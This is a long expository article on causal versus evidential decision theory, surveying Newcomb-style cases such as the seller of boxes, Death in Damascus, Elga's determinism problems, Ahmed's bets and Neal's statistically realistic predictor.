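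The seller, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, also has an obvious reason to make her offer, because she could make a living from CDT agents. Someone who ignores Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever give away a million dollars in this way has less reason to ignore the seller.

### Paying twenty cents to avoid the offer

A loss on average may not trouble a causal theorist, who disagrees with evidential theorists about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case into a *Dutch book*, a series of offers that someone accepts even though together they guarantee a loss.

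The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she won't offer him the boxes. She hasn't tried to predict his answer to this offer, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday. She makes the extra offer before the sale because if she planned to sell him a box and then charge a small fee to undo the purchase, he would foresee this and not buy.

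On Monday, a CDT agent treats his purchase on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, a certain loss that he could have avoided by declining both offers. Tuesday's choice is at fault, since an EDT agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

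In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents also disagree with their later selves about whether to bind themselves to take one box, but the predictor examines them between the two decisions, which justifies the change. In this case, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday.

A causal theorist could say that on Tuesday the buyer should follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. That saves the 20 cents, because buying nothing is a better policy than paying to be left alone. But it doesn't help when there is only one decision, and it has strange results in other cases. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box. If she had no decision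 to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in letting the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better under every set.

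### Beliefs that shift during deliberation

The calculation that makes a box seem worth $1.50 uses the beliefs the buyer has before he starts to choose. Many causal theorists think he should consider what he learns about himself while deliberating. They developed this idea for a case that Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had already listed Aleppo.

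In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death predicts perfectly. EDT and FDT agents stay in Damascus, since they will die either way and staying saves them $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay believes that Death will be in Damascus, so she prefers to flee. But once she expects to flee, she believes that Death will be in Aleppo, so she prefers to stay.

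James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, building on work by Brian Skyrms, treat these reversals as steps in a single deliberation. The agent starts out unsure what she will do. When an act looks better, she becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose it, revises her beliefs about Death to match, and calculates again. She stops when the two acts look equally good:

P(Death in Aleppo) × 1,000,000 = P(Death in Damascus) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

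This happens when she gives Damascus a probability of 50.05% and Aleppo 49.95%. At that point, Joyce permits her to go to either city, while William Harper thinks she should choose at random with these probabilities. Arntzenius holds that CDT then tells her only what to believe. Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive in a theory that is supposed to guide action.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, uses the same idea to answer Oesterheld and Conitzer. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. A buyer who has settled on Box 1 believes that Box 2 is probably full, so he cannot rationally settle on Box 1, and likewise for Box 2. He cannot rationally settle on buying nothing either, because the seller has then probably filled both boxes. Since no choice is ratifiable, he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee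 how his indecision will end, he will pick the full box about half the time and make 50 cents on average. He then does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee how it will end. Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that there is no rational advice to give. In that case, a buyer who expects to buy a box anyway should pay the 20 cents, but CDT would not have endorsed the purchase that makes paying worthwhile.

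This is a good reply to the charge that CDT recommends buying a box, but it leaves the buyer with no recommendation whenever the seller predicts accurately enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will choose at random. She only needs to predict that he will toss a coin, not how it will land. If he knows that he will toss a coin, he should expect two empty boxes and prefer to buy nothing, so random choice isn't ratifiable either.

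Schwarz is more troubled by a case from Dmitri Gallow in which CDT does endorse a losing choice. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent is predicted to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose the agent takes A. If she decides to keep it, B probably holds $100, so she would gain $40 by swapping. If she decides to swap, A probably holds the debt, so she is again $40 better off swapping. Swapping is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and the agent who swaps pays $60 for an empty box. An EDT agent keeps her first box and loses nothing. Schwarz answers that the predictor treats the two agents differently, putting a debt in the CDT agent's first box but not in the EDT agent's. That is true, but the CDT agent could also have an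 empty first box if she were someone who kept it.

### Dicing with Death

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed made fleeing free and let the man in Damascus pay a small fee to have a coin decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will use the coin but not how it will land. He will almost certainly die if he decides for himself, but has an even chance of surviving if he uses the coin.

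CDT never recommends the coin. Since the agent treats Death's location as fixed, tossing the coin seems worth the average of going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus, minus the fee. The better city seems worth at least that average, so it always looks better than the coin. In Levinstein and Soares's version, where life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, the coin seems worth $499 and the better city at least $500. The same arithmetic makes one of the seller's boxes look worth $1.50.

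In a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that the result depends on what Death can foresee. A CDT agent who ends up undecided must have some tie-breaking process in her head, which may be as hard to predict as a coin. Schwarz sets the value of life at 10 and the fee at *d*, and finds these average results:

| Death foresees how indecision ends | Death foresees the coin | CDT agent | EDT agent |
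|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − d |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 5 − d |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the top two rows, but only if the EDT agent cannot also leave the matter undecided. The EDT agent would do so if she could, because it would be good evidence of an even chance of survival at no cost.

Ahmed's case is the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend indecision there, because an undecided agent knows that she will die and every definite act looks better to her. No act is stable either, so CDT recommends nothing. He finds this awkward but defensible. If the fee for tossing the coin were the loss of both arms, a person about to toss it would see that going straight to Aleppo offered the same chance of survival with her arms intact. He allows that deciding to toss the coin has the highest value among the unstable options, so a causal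 theorist could add a rule that favours it.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) doubts that Death could have the powers Ahmed gives him. If the agent herself cannot know how she will break the tie, it is puzzling how Death could. He might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never met him before. He might simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would stop at the same point of indecision.

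The second argument works only if Death simulates nothing but her reasons. Whatever breaks the tie happens in her brain, so a complete copy of her brain would break it the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point about any agent who chooses deterministically. Doubts about uncanny predictors are also a weaker objection to the case of the seller of boxes, who only has to predict slightly better than chance.

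Lu also argues that our intuitions about the coin come from a different situation. If a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's body, the kicker should use a device that randomises the direction of the kick, even if it leaves a small scar, because it removes the signs that the goalkeeper relies on. But if the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, closes his eyes and still saves 99%, Lu thinks that the device is pointless, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper. However, a kicker who believes the 99% figure expects to score once in a hundred attempts without the device and half the time with it. Lu's intuition is much easier to share if we quietly doubt that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed could be so good.

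Levinstein and Soares designed a variant in which the result is the same under any theory of deliberation. Staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo are both free, and escaping Death is worth $1,000. The agent may also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500 overall, and surviving there −$1. Wherever Death is waiting, both cities seem better than Olympus to a CDT agent, so she goes to one of them, dies, and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb the mountain and collect $500. Because the argument rests on dominance, a causal theorist who accepts taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can accept this result too. The seller of boxes is a harder case for such a theorist, because buying a box does not dominate buying nothing.

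### What each predictor exploits

The letter-writer exploits a correlation between paying and termites that he created by choosing whom to write to. Being a payer is evidence about termites only after the letter arrives, and the EDT agent treats that evidence as a reason to pay. The seller exploits a correlation between the box the CDT agent chooses and the box she left empty, which he knows about but ignores when deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents respect too many correlations and CDT agents too few. An FDT agent loses money to neither predictor because she treats the forecasts as depending on her decision and the termites as independent of it. However, the same reasoning leads her to take the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case.

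EDT agents will also pay in advance for protection. Before any letter arrives, a woman who knows that she would pay the predictor, and that 1% of houses have termites, expects the scheme to cost her $990. She would pay a neighbour up to that amount to burn the letter unopened, and would lose the fee for certain, just as the CDT agent loses his 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that EDT agents disagree with their later selves in this case. An evidential theorist can at least explain her change of mind by the arrival of the letter, whereas nothing happens to the CDT agent between Monday and Tuesday.

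Both victims also turn down a remedy. The woman with the letter could have her house inspected before she replies. But she knows that she would then refuse to pay, whatever the inspector found, and that the predictor would have foreseen this, so having an inspection would be evidence of termites. She would rather pay the $1,000 without one. The buyer of boxes could protect himself by choosing with a coin that the seller cannot predict, but he would not pay anything for the coin, because one of the boxes already looks at least as good to him as a random choice between them.

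## Saying truly whether the world is deterministic

The letter-writer and the seller of boxes both need some skill at predicting people. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago fix what everyone will do, so together they are equivalent to a perfect forecast, although nobody has made one. Elga (2022) showed in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this is a problem for CDT even when an agent only wants to tell the truth.

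### Two problems for one agent

Laws are deterministic if they, together with a complete description of the world at one time, entail a complete description at every other time. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws, perhaps those of Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. An agent has strong evidence for D and is 99% confident of it, though Elga's argument requires only that her confidence be above 50%. Somebody asks her whether D is true. She raises her hand for "yes" or keeps it down for "no", and she cares only about giving the true answer. She is certain that her answer has no influence on the laws. It seems obvious that she should say "yes".

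Suppose the same agent has the same beliefs but different desires. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand now. H is only about 1900, so it can be true even if D is false. She values the truth of H at $1,000,000 and keeping her hand down at $1,000.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
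| Keep hand down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the predictor's forecast. She cannot change what happened in 1900, and she gets $1,000 more by keeping her hand down, whether H is true or false. Anyone who takes both boxes for this reason should also keep her hand down.

Supporters of CDT therefore want her to say "yes" in the truth-telling problem and keep her hand down in the 1900 problem. Elga, who is one of them, proved that no ordinary version of CDT recommends both.

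### A different past or a broken law

A CDT agent evaluates an act by asking what would happen if she performed it. Suppose D is true and she is going to raise her hand. The laws and the state of the world in 1900 entail that she will, so if she kept her hand down instead, either the past or the laws would have to be different. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that she controls neither, so it seems CDT should hold both fixed. But then her choice is fixed too. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2022), wants to keep both the laws and the initial conditions, and notes that standard theories of counterfactuals have to give up one of them.

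On David Lewis's account, when we imagine someone acting differently, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the act, then allow a small "miracle" that violates the actual laws. For example, a neuron fires that did not actually fire, and the hand stays down. So if D is true in the actual world, it is false in the imagined one.

Lewis's account gives the result causal theorists want in the 1900 problem, because the state of the world in 1900 is the same whatever the agent does. But it gives a strange result in the truth-telling problem, which Williamson and Sandgren (2021) work through in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose D is true. If she says "yes", she is right, but if she had said "no", D would have been false and she would still have been right. If she says "no", she is wrong, but if she had said "yes", D would have been false and she would still have been wrong.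 So in this case changing her answer would not help her. If D is false, "no" is normally the right answer.

Say she thinks she is equally likely to give either answer:

| What is actually the case | Probability | If she said "yes" | If she said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she says "yes" | 0.495 | Right | Right |
| D is true and she says "no" | 0.495 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | 0.01 | Wrong | Right |

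Her chance of being right is 0.495 for "yes" and 0.505 for "no". Under this version of CDT, she should deny a theory that she is 99% sure is true. More evidence for D would narrow the gap, but "no" would have the higher chance until she was certain of D, when the two chances would be equal.

Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. He argues that the past would differ only in tiny ways, such as a slightly different arrangement of atoms, and that it is not absurd to say so. On his account, "yes" has a 99% chance of being right. But in the 1900 problem, if she raised her hand and D were true, the world in 1900 would have been in a state that led to this, and H would be true. So she should raise her hand for the million, which amounts to taking one box.

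Williamson and Sandgren object that the same problem arises for Dorr's account in a different case. They imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and nearly certain that the universe was once in a particular state. She has to endorse or deny in a paper that the universe was once in that state. If the past varies with her choice, then by the same reasoning as before, she would do no worse by denying it. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), Schwarz adds that even if H would have been true had the agent raised her hand, it would not have been true *because* she raised it. He asks why an act should count as good when nothing good results from it.

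### Elga's proof

Elga's proof covers every theory he calls *suppositional*, meaning every theory on which an act's value is its expected value under the probabilities the agent has when she supposes that she performs it. EDT is suppositional because conditioning on an act is a way of supposing it. Versions of CDT usually suppose an act by *imaging*. In the simplest form of imaging, the agent moves the probability of each possibility she considers to the nearest possibility in which she performs the act. The table above does this, using Lewis's measure of nearness. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) adds that imaging should not change the probability of anything the agent is certain she cannot influence.

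The proof makes very few assumptions about supposition. When the agent supposes an act, her probabilities must still add up to 1, and they must all go to possibilities in which she performs it. Let the letters stand for whatever probabilities a theory assigns:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

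The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 led to her raising it, so H is true. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, H is false.

In the truth-telling problem, raising her hand is right if D is true, which has probability *a* on that supposition. Keeping it down is right if D is false, which has probability *d* + *f*. So "yes" is better only if

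a > d + f

In the 1900 problem, let the large prize be M and the small one T. Raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down is better only if

a + b − d < T/M

Causal theorists think she should keep her hand down however large M is compared with T. The left-hand side must therefore be no greater than zero, which means that

a + b ≤ d

Since probabilities are never negative, the truth-telling problem requires *a* to be greater than *d*, while the 1900 problem requires *a* to be no greater than *d*, so no theory can meet both requirements. If the prizes were always $1,000,000 and $1,000, a theory could handle both problems by making *a* larger than *d* by less than 0.001, but it would fail once the large prize was big enough.

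The proof applies to the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce, and to any future suppositional theory. Elga also proves that no agent who is more than 50% confident of D can hold both H and D fixed. If H has the same probability on both suppositions, then *a* + *b* = *d*. If D does too, then *a* = *e*. The second row sums to 1, so (*a* + *b*) + *a* + *f* = 1, and *a*, which is now the agent's probability for D, cannot be more than one half.

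### Ahmed's bets on the laws and the past

Elga adapted both problems from Arif Ahmed. The counterexample in Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) is a bet on whether a deterministic theory is true, and it differs only in detail from Elga's truth-telling problem. Ahmed argued that CDT could escape his objection only by accepting incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world.

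Ahmed published a thought experiment about betting on the past in 2014, and a draft of the argument is titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*. The thought experiment involves Suzie, who believes that determinism is true and that she can still choose freely. She must take one of two bets on P, the claim that the past and the actual laws determine that she takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
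|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because it leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and she cannot control the past. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. A bookmaker could therefore win $1 from her each time she took Bet 1.

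Two-boxers often reply that one-boxers get rich only because the predictor favours them. That reply is less persuasive here, because Suzie could have won a dollar from the same bookmaker. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, including causal theorists, preferred Bet 2. The case also requires only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold, rather than an uncanny predictor. It works even without full determinism. Suppose the laws make it only 80% likely that a state of the distant past matches her choice, and the payoffs are now $3 and −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 and −$3 for Bet 2. CDT still recommends Bet 1, which loses 20 cents on average, while Bet 2 gains 20 cents.

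Schwarz thinks the story is misleading. If P is only the proposition that something causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so it isn't beyond her control. The bookmaker also needs a way to settle the bet. If he does this by watching which bet she takes, her winnings depend on her act and not on the past, and even CDT recommends Bet 2. If P is instead a plain description of the world thousands of years ago, Schwarz thinks the case looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards the CDT answer. He thinks the bet on the laws is the real challenge.

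Elga's version avoids both difficulties because he defines H by the state of the world in 1900 and the agent simply wants H to be true. But few people have wanted a proposition like that to be true, so intuitions about the 1900 problem are weaker evidence than intuitions about telling the truth.

A causal theorist could also say that Suzie does influence the past. On agency theories of causation, one thing causes another if someone could use the first to control the second. Ahmed objects that every act in a deterministic world would then affect the events that led to it, and he thinks a theory with that result is no longer a theory of causation. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, accepts something close to influence on the past in the strangest versions of Newcomb's problem. He proposes that causation is strange in those cases, so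 CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

### Whether there is anything to decide

James Joyce replied to Ahmed that Suzie has no real decision to make. Only one act is possible for her in any given state of the world, so when she considers these states she is working out what she will do rather than deciding what to do. Joyce does not think that determinism rules out all decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can think just about whether it will rain and ignore what the past determines, but Suzie can't, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

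Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, ask why caring about what the past determines should deprive an agent of a decision she would otherwise have. They also describe a case in which each possible state rules out only one of three acts. The first act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two pays $10 in every state that allows it. Clearly the agent has a choice and should not take the first act, but CDT recommends it if she is confident enough that she is in the state that rules it out.

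Schwarz is tempted by the related view that there is no fact about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the suppositions CDT needs are undefined. This is easier to accept for the bet on the past than for the bet on the laws, since a scientist with overwhelming evidence for a theory should be able to say that it is true.

### Law-abiding and selective causal theories

Williamson and Sandgren try to make CDT recommend answering "yes" by keeping the laws the same whatever the agent does. One of their two methods uses *impossible worlds*, which are descriptions of how things could not be. The agent imagines a world with the same past and the same laws in which she does something else. They require this world to contain as few impossibilities as it can, which rules out her saying both "yes" and "no". If D is true, it stays true when she imagines saying "no", so "yes" is the better answer.

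Their other method changes what the question means. Someone who asks about the laws wants to know whether D is true of the actual world, not of a world where the agent answers differently. If she had said "no", a miracle would have occurred in that imagined world, but this would not alter the laws of the actual world, so her answer would still have been wrong about the actual world.

Both methods avoid Elga's proof by rejecting part of its framework. With impossible worlds, for example, the zeros in his table can become positive. Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2014 but was uneasy about relying on inconsistent outcomes. Critics of FDT object that it asks agents to suppose the impossible, but causal theorists who use impossible worlds cannot make that objection as easily.

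These repairs create a new problem. Suppose a physicist tells the agent that D, if true, determines that she will say "no". Anyone who says "yes" in her position is then certain to be wrong, yet the repaired theory still recommends "yes" because her confidence in D has not changed. Sandgren and Williamson therefore propose Selective Causal Decision Theory, in which the agent ignores, for each act, the outcomes that she knows would violate the actual laws. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to 1, then calculates causal expected value as usual. In Suzie's case, this excludes winning $10 and losing $10. Bet 1 is left with a loss of $1 and Bet 2 with a gain of $1, so she takes Bet 2.

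The same rule departs from the causal answer to the 1900 problem. Suppose H has a probability of one half whether or not D is true. When the agent evaluates raising her hand, she excludes the state in which D is true and H is false. H then has a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99, and the act is worth about $990,000. When she evaluates keeping her hand down, she excludes the state in which both are true, and the act is worth about $11,000, so she raises her hand. The selective theory still recommends two boxes in the usual Newcomb's problem, where a wrong forecast would not break any law of nature. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2021), doubts that it can do so in every version.

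It is also unclear how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break a law. If certainty is required, the theory again recommends Bet 1 when Suzie has a 1% doubt about what the past determines. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and a tiny change in confidence could reverse its recommendation. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge, but do not choose among the three standards.

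### Beliefs that change before the act

Fusco tries to save both verdicts without impossible worlds. She treats the laws as a predictor and draws on the view, used earlier to answer the seller of boxes, that a CDT agent should revise her beliefs as she learns what she is likely to do. Elga's agent begins both problems with the same probabilities, but the prizes are different. As she leans towards raising her hand in the truth-telling problem, she becomes more confident of H. In the 1900 problem, she leans the other way and becomes less confident of H. Her probabilities therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts, so Fusco argues that Elga's two inequalities no longer apply to the same probabilities.

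She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If she starts out 75% confident that she will stay, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, she becomes surer that she will stay, and she stays. In a second case, a different predictor puts $20 in her bank account if he expects her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he expects. This time she goes, because going gets her an extra $5. She therefore rationally acts differently in the two cases, even though she starts with the same beliefs about what she will do.

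Fusco adds up the prizes for an agent who faces both of Elga's problems at once. Suppose a true answer is worth $*k*. Since the agent is nearly sure of D, she compares about $*k* for raising her hand with $1,000 for keeping it down, and takes the larger. If *k* is above 1,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so a causal theorist can let her raise it.

However, changing the agent's beliefs does not remove the conflict in the truth-telling problem. If she treats H as beyond her influence, as the 1900 problem requires, then *a* + *b* = *d* at every stage of her deliberation. So *a* is never greater than *d*, and "yes" is never more likely to be right than "no", even when she is almost certain she will say "yes". The woman in Hoboken does not face this conflict, because she only needs to hold the forecasts fixed. To get both verdicts Elga wanted, his agent must also change what she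 holds fixed, holding the laws fixed when she is asked about them and the past fixed when she cares about it.

Elga had suggested exploring a theory of this kind, and McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024) develops a reply based on context. Such a theory fits how people ordinarily reason about what would have happened, holding different things fixed for different purposes. Elga worries that nobody has a general rule for what to hold fixed, especially in decisions that combine the two problems, such as Fusco's.

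### What EDT answers

An EDT agent says "yes", provided her answer is not strong evidence about the laws. She is 99% confident of D conditional on either answer, so "yes" has a 99% chance of being right and "no" has a 1% chance. If the physicist tells her that D determines she will say "no", she says "no", because saying "yes" would then be conclusive evidence that D is false.

In the 1900 problem, an evidential decision theorist raises her hand for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. H is at least 99% likely if she raises her hand and at most 1% likely if she keeps it down. She also takes Bet 2 from Suzie's bookmaker. EDT is a suppositional theory, and Elga's proof is not a problem for it because EDT does not recommend taking both boxes.

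EDT handles the case easily because its agent considers only ways the actual world might be. In each of them the past, the laws and her act are consistent, so she never has to imagine a miracle or a different 1900. Ahmed compares the causal theorist to someone who learns from an oracle that Federer will win 95% of his future tennis matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. It would be foolish to bet on Federer in the next match on clay. In Ahmed's view, the causal theorist makes the same mistake by judging Bet 1 on how it does in nearby possible worlds, although Suzie knows that it loses in the actual one.

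This is a good argument about Suzie's bet, where the EDT agent is certain to win and the CDT agent is certain to lose. The truth-telling problem gives EDT less support, because agents who follow Dorr's version of CDT or the law-abiding version also answer "yes". An EDT agent can answer Elga's two questions easily only because EDT gives up two-boxing, which a causal theorist will not count as an advantage. The woman with the letter about termites also considers only ways the actual world might be, and she pays $1,000 for news about her house even though paying does nothing to improve the house.

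## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that could exist

The state of the world in 1900 can serve as a perfect forecast, but nobody could use it to decide what to put in a box. Most of the predictors in the other cases are almost as far from ordinary life. If nothing like them could exist, intuitions about these cases may be poor evidence about how real people should decide.

J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything a reader naturally takes Newcomb's story to mean. Ahmed, who defends EDT, called even a version with a 90% accurate predictor "science-fictional" and said no real person would ever face it. In a chapter of Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), José Luis Bermúdez asked whether the problem exists at all. He rejected every real-life example others had proposed, and challenged anyone who thinks the problem counts against EDT to describe a case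 in full and explain how a rational person in it could come to have the probabilities it requires.

A blog post on Ahmed's work, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, replies that the agent only needs to believe that someone has predicted her choice. Suppose she has swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter lets her take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $10. The experimenter says that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 if she took only that box then and nothing if she took both. She has watched other people, who may be paid actors, face this choice day after day. The post suggests that many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. The experimenter uses her earlier choice as the prediction,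 and so needs no special insight into her mind.

### Forecasts from ordinary statistics

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, took up Bermúdez's challenge in August 2026. His predictor sorts people into groups and learns how often the members of each group take one box. One group might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These traits need not cause anyone's choice. Neal points out that groups of people differ on average in almost everything they do, so they almost certainly differ in how often they take one box.

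The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most members of their group do. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. This method correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the same accuracy for both. The predictor can correctly predict about 77% of each by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

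In another of Neal's examples, the predictor is 94% accurate. A tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the group, even though most of the group's members take both boxes.

Neal invented these proportions to show what is possible, and nobody has measured how accurate such a predictor would be. He assumes 70% accuracy for most of his calculations. At that accuracy, an EDT agent expects $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking both, so EDT and CDT clearly disagree.

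The predictor would have to deceive people to collect her data, because what people say they would do in an imaginary case may differ from what they do when a million dollars is at stake. She would have to convince a sample of people that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy, and watch what they choose. If their choices are too hard to predict with that accuracy, she tries a lower figure on new people. Neal concedes that she might never find a suitable figure above 50.05%, but he thinks this is unlikely.

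The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a similar deception in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. They also said that 92% of previous one-boxers had found the prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. There was no such program. 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Even so, the result makes an accuracy well above 50.05% plausible.

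### What the chooser knows about herself

The hardest of Neal's conditions to meet is that nothing the agent knows about herself should make her doubt that the predictor's accuracy applies to her. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show that fails this condition. An oracle named Cassandra, right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and wins $1,000. Neal objects that she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty, because she knew that nearly all such students take both boxes. In effect she faced the open version of the problem, in which even EDT recommends taking both.

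The predictor therefore has to keep some information from the agent. If the groups depend on gene variants and the agent doesn't know which variant she has, the overall accuracy applies to her exactly. It can also apply if she knows her group but has no idea how its members choose. Taking one box is then some evidence that people in her group tend to take one box, and therefore that the predictor expected her to do so.

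Private knowledge is a greater threat. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the agent has a trait that only 20% of people share and that the predictor ignores. In one of Neal's calculations, she should then give the forecast only a 56% chance of being right about her. This does not meet his condition, but it is still enough for EDT to recommend one box. In the least favourable of his numerical examples where the agent does not know how the predictor treats her group, the accuracies are 0.769 for one-boxing and 0.287 for two-boxing. Their sum is 1.056, and EDT recommends one box whenever the sum exceeds 1.001. So EDT and CDT can disagree even when Neal's condition fails, which makes Bermúdez's challenge easier to meet.

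An agent may also think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems new to her, and doubt that anyone could have foreseen it from her group. Neal replies that the predictor can conceal the groups or make them narrower. He adds that we only need to be able to imagine a case without fantastic elements. This seems a fair answer to Bermúdez, who asked for a single case, though it works only for an agent who considers her reasoning fairly typical.

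### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues for taking both boxes by first considering simpler cases. The first is the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Defenders of EDT explain this by saying that she can already tell from her craving whether she is likely to have the lesion. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and the lesion tends to make people reason like causal theorists. Her craving is no longer evidence of the lesion, so EDT now implies that she should not smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, because refraining still would not prevent cancer.

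In an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in Toronto. Every opaque box is filled if most people there would take one box, and left empty if most would take both. The agent knows that 80% of them would make the same choice, but not which choice. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely and sees herself as typical, her choice has an 80% chance of matching the majority's. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet everyone in the city finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

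An evidential theorist can instead compare people across many cities. If most people one-box in half the cities and two-box in the other half, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal accepts a similar point about prisoner's dilemmas but replies that people can't choose which group they belong to.

Neal then returns to individual forecasts and imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and favourite books. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The agent doesn't know which, or how any of them relates to her choice. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real. He suspects that people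 miss this because they cannot picture so many possible connections at once.

Ahmed had already replied to an argument of this kind. When the agent learns how her choice and the forecast are connected, her choice may stop being evidence about what is in the box. Ahmed thinks she then faces a different problem, and that assuming the answer must stay the same begs the question against EDT. Neal's argument does need this assumption. An evidential theorist can disagree with Neal as soon as he removes the craving, since the craving was her reason for allowing the agent to smoke. But Neal's examples do make one-boxing less attractive to anyone who favoured it out of a vague sense that the choice controls the forecast, because it is hard to feel that one controls old library records.

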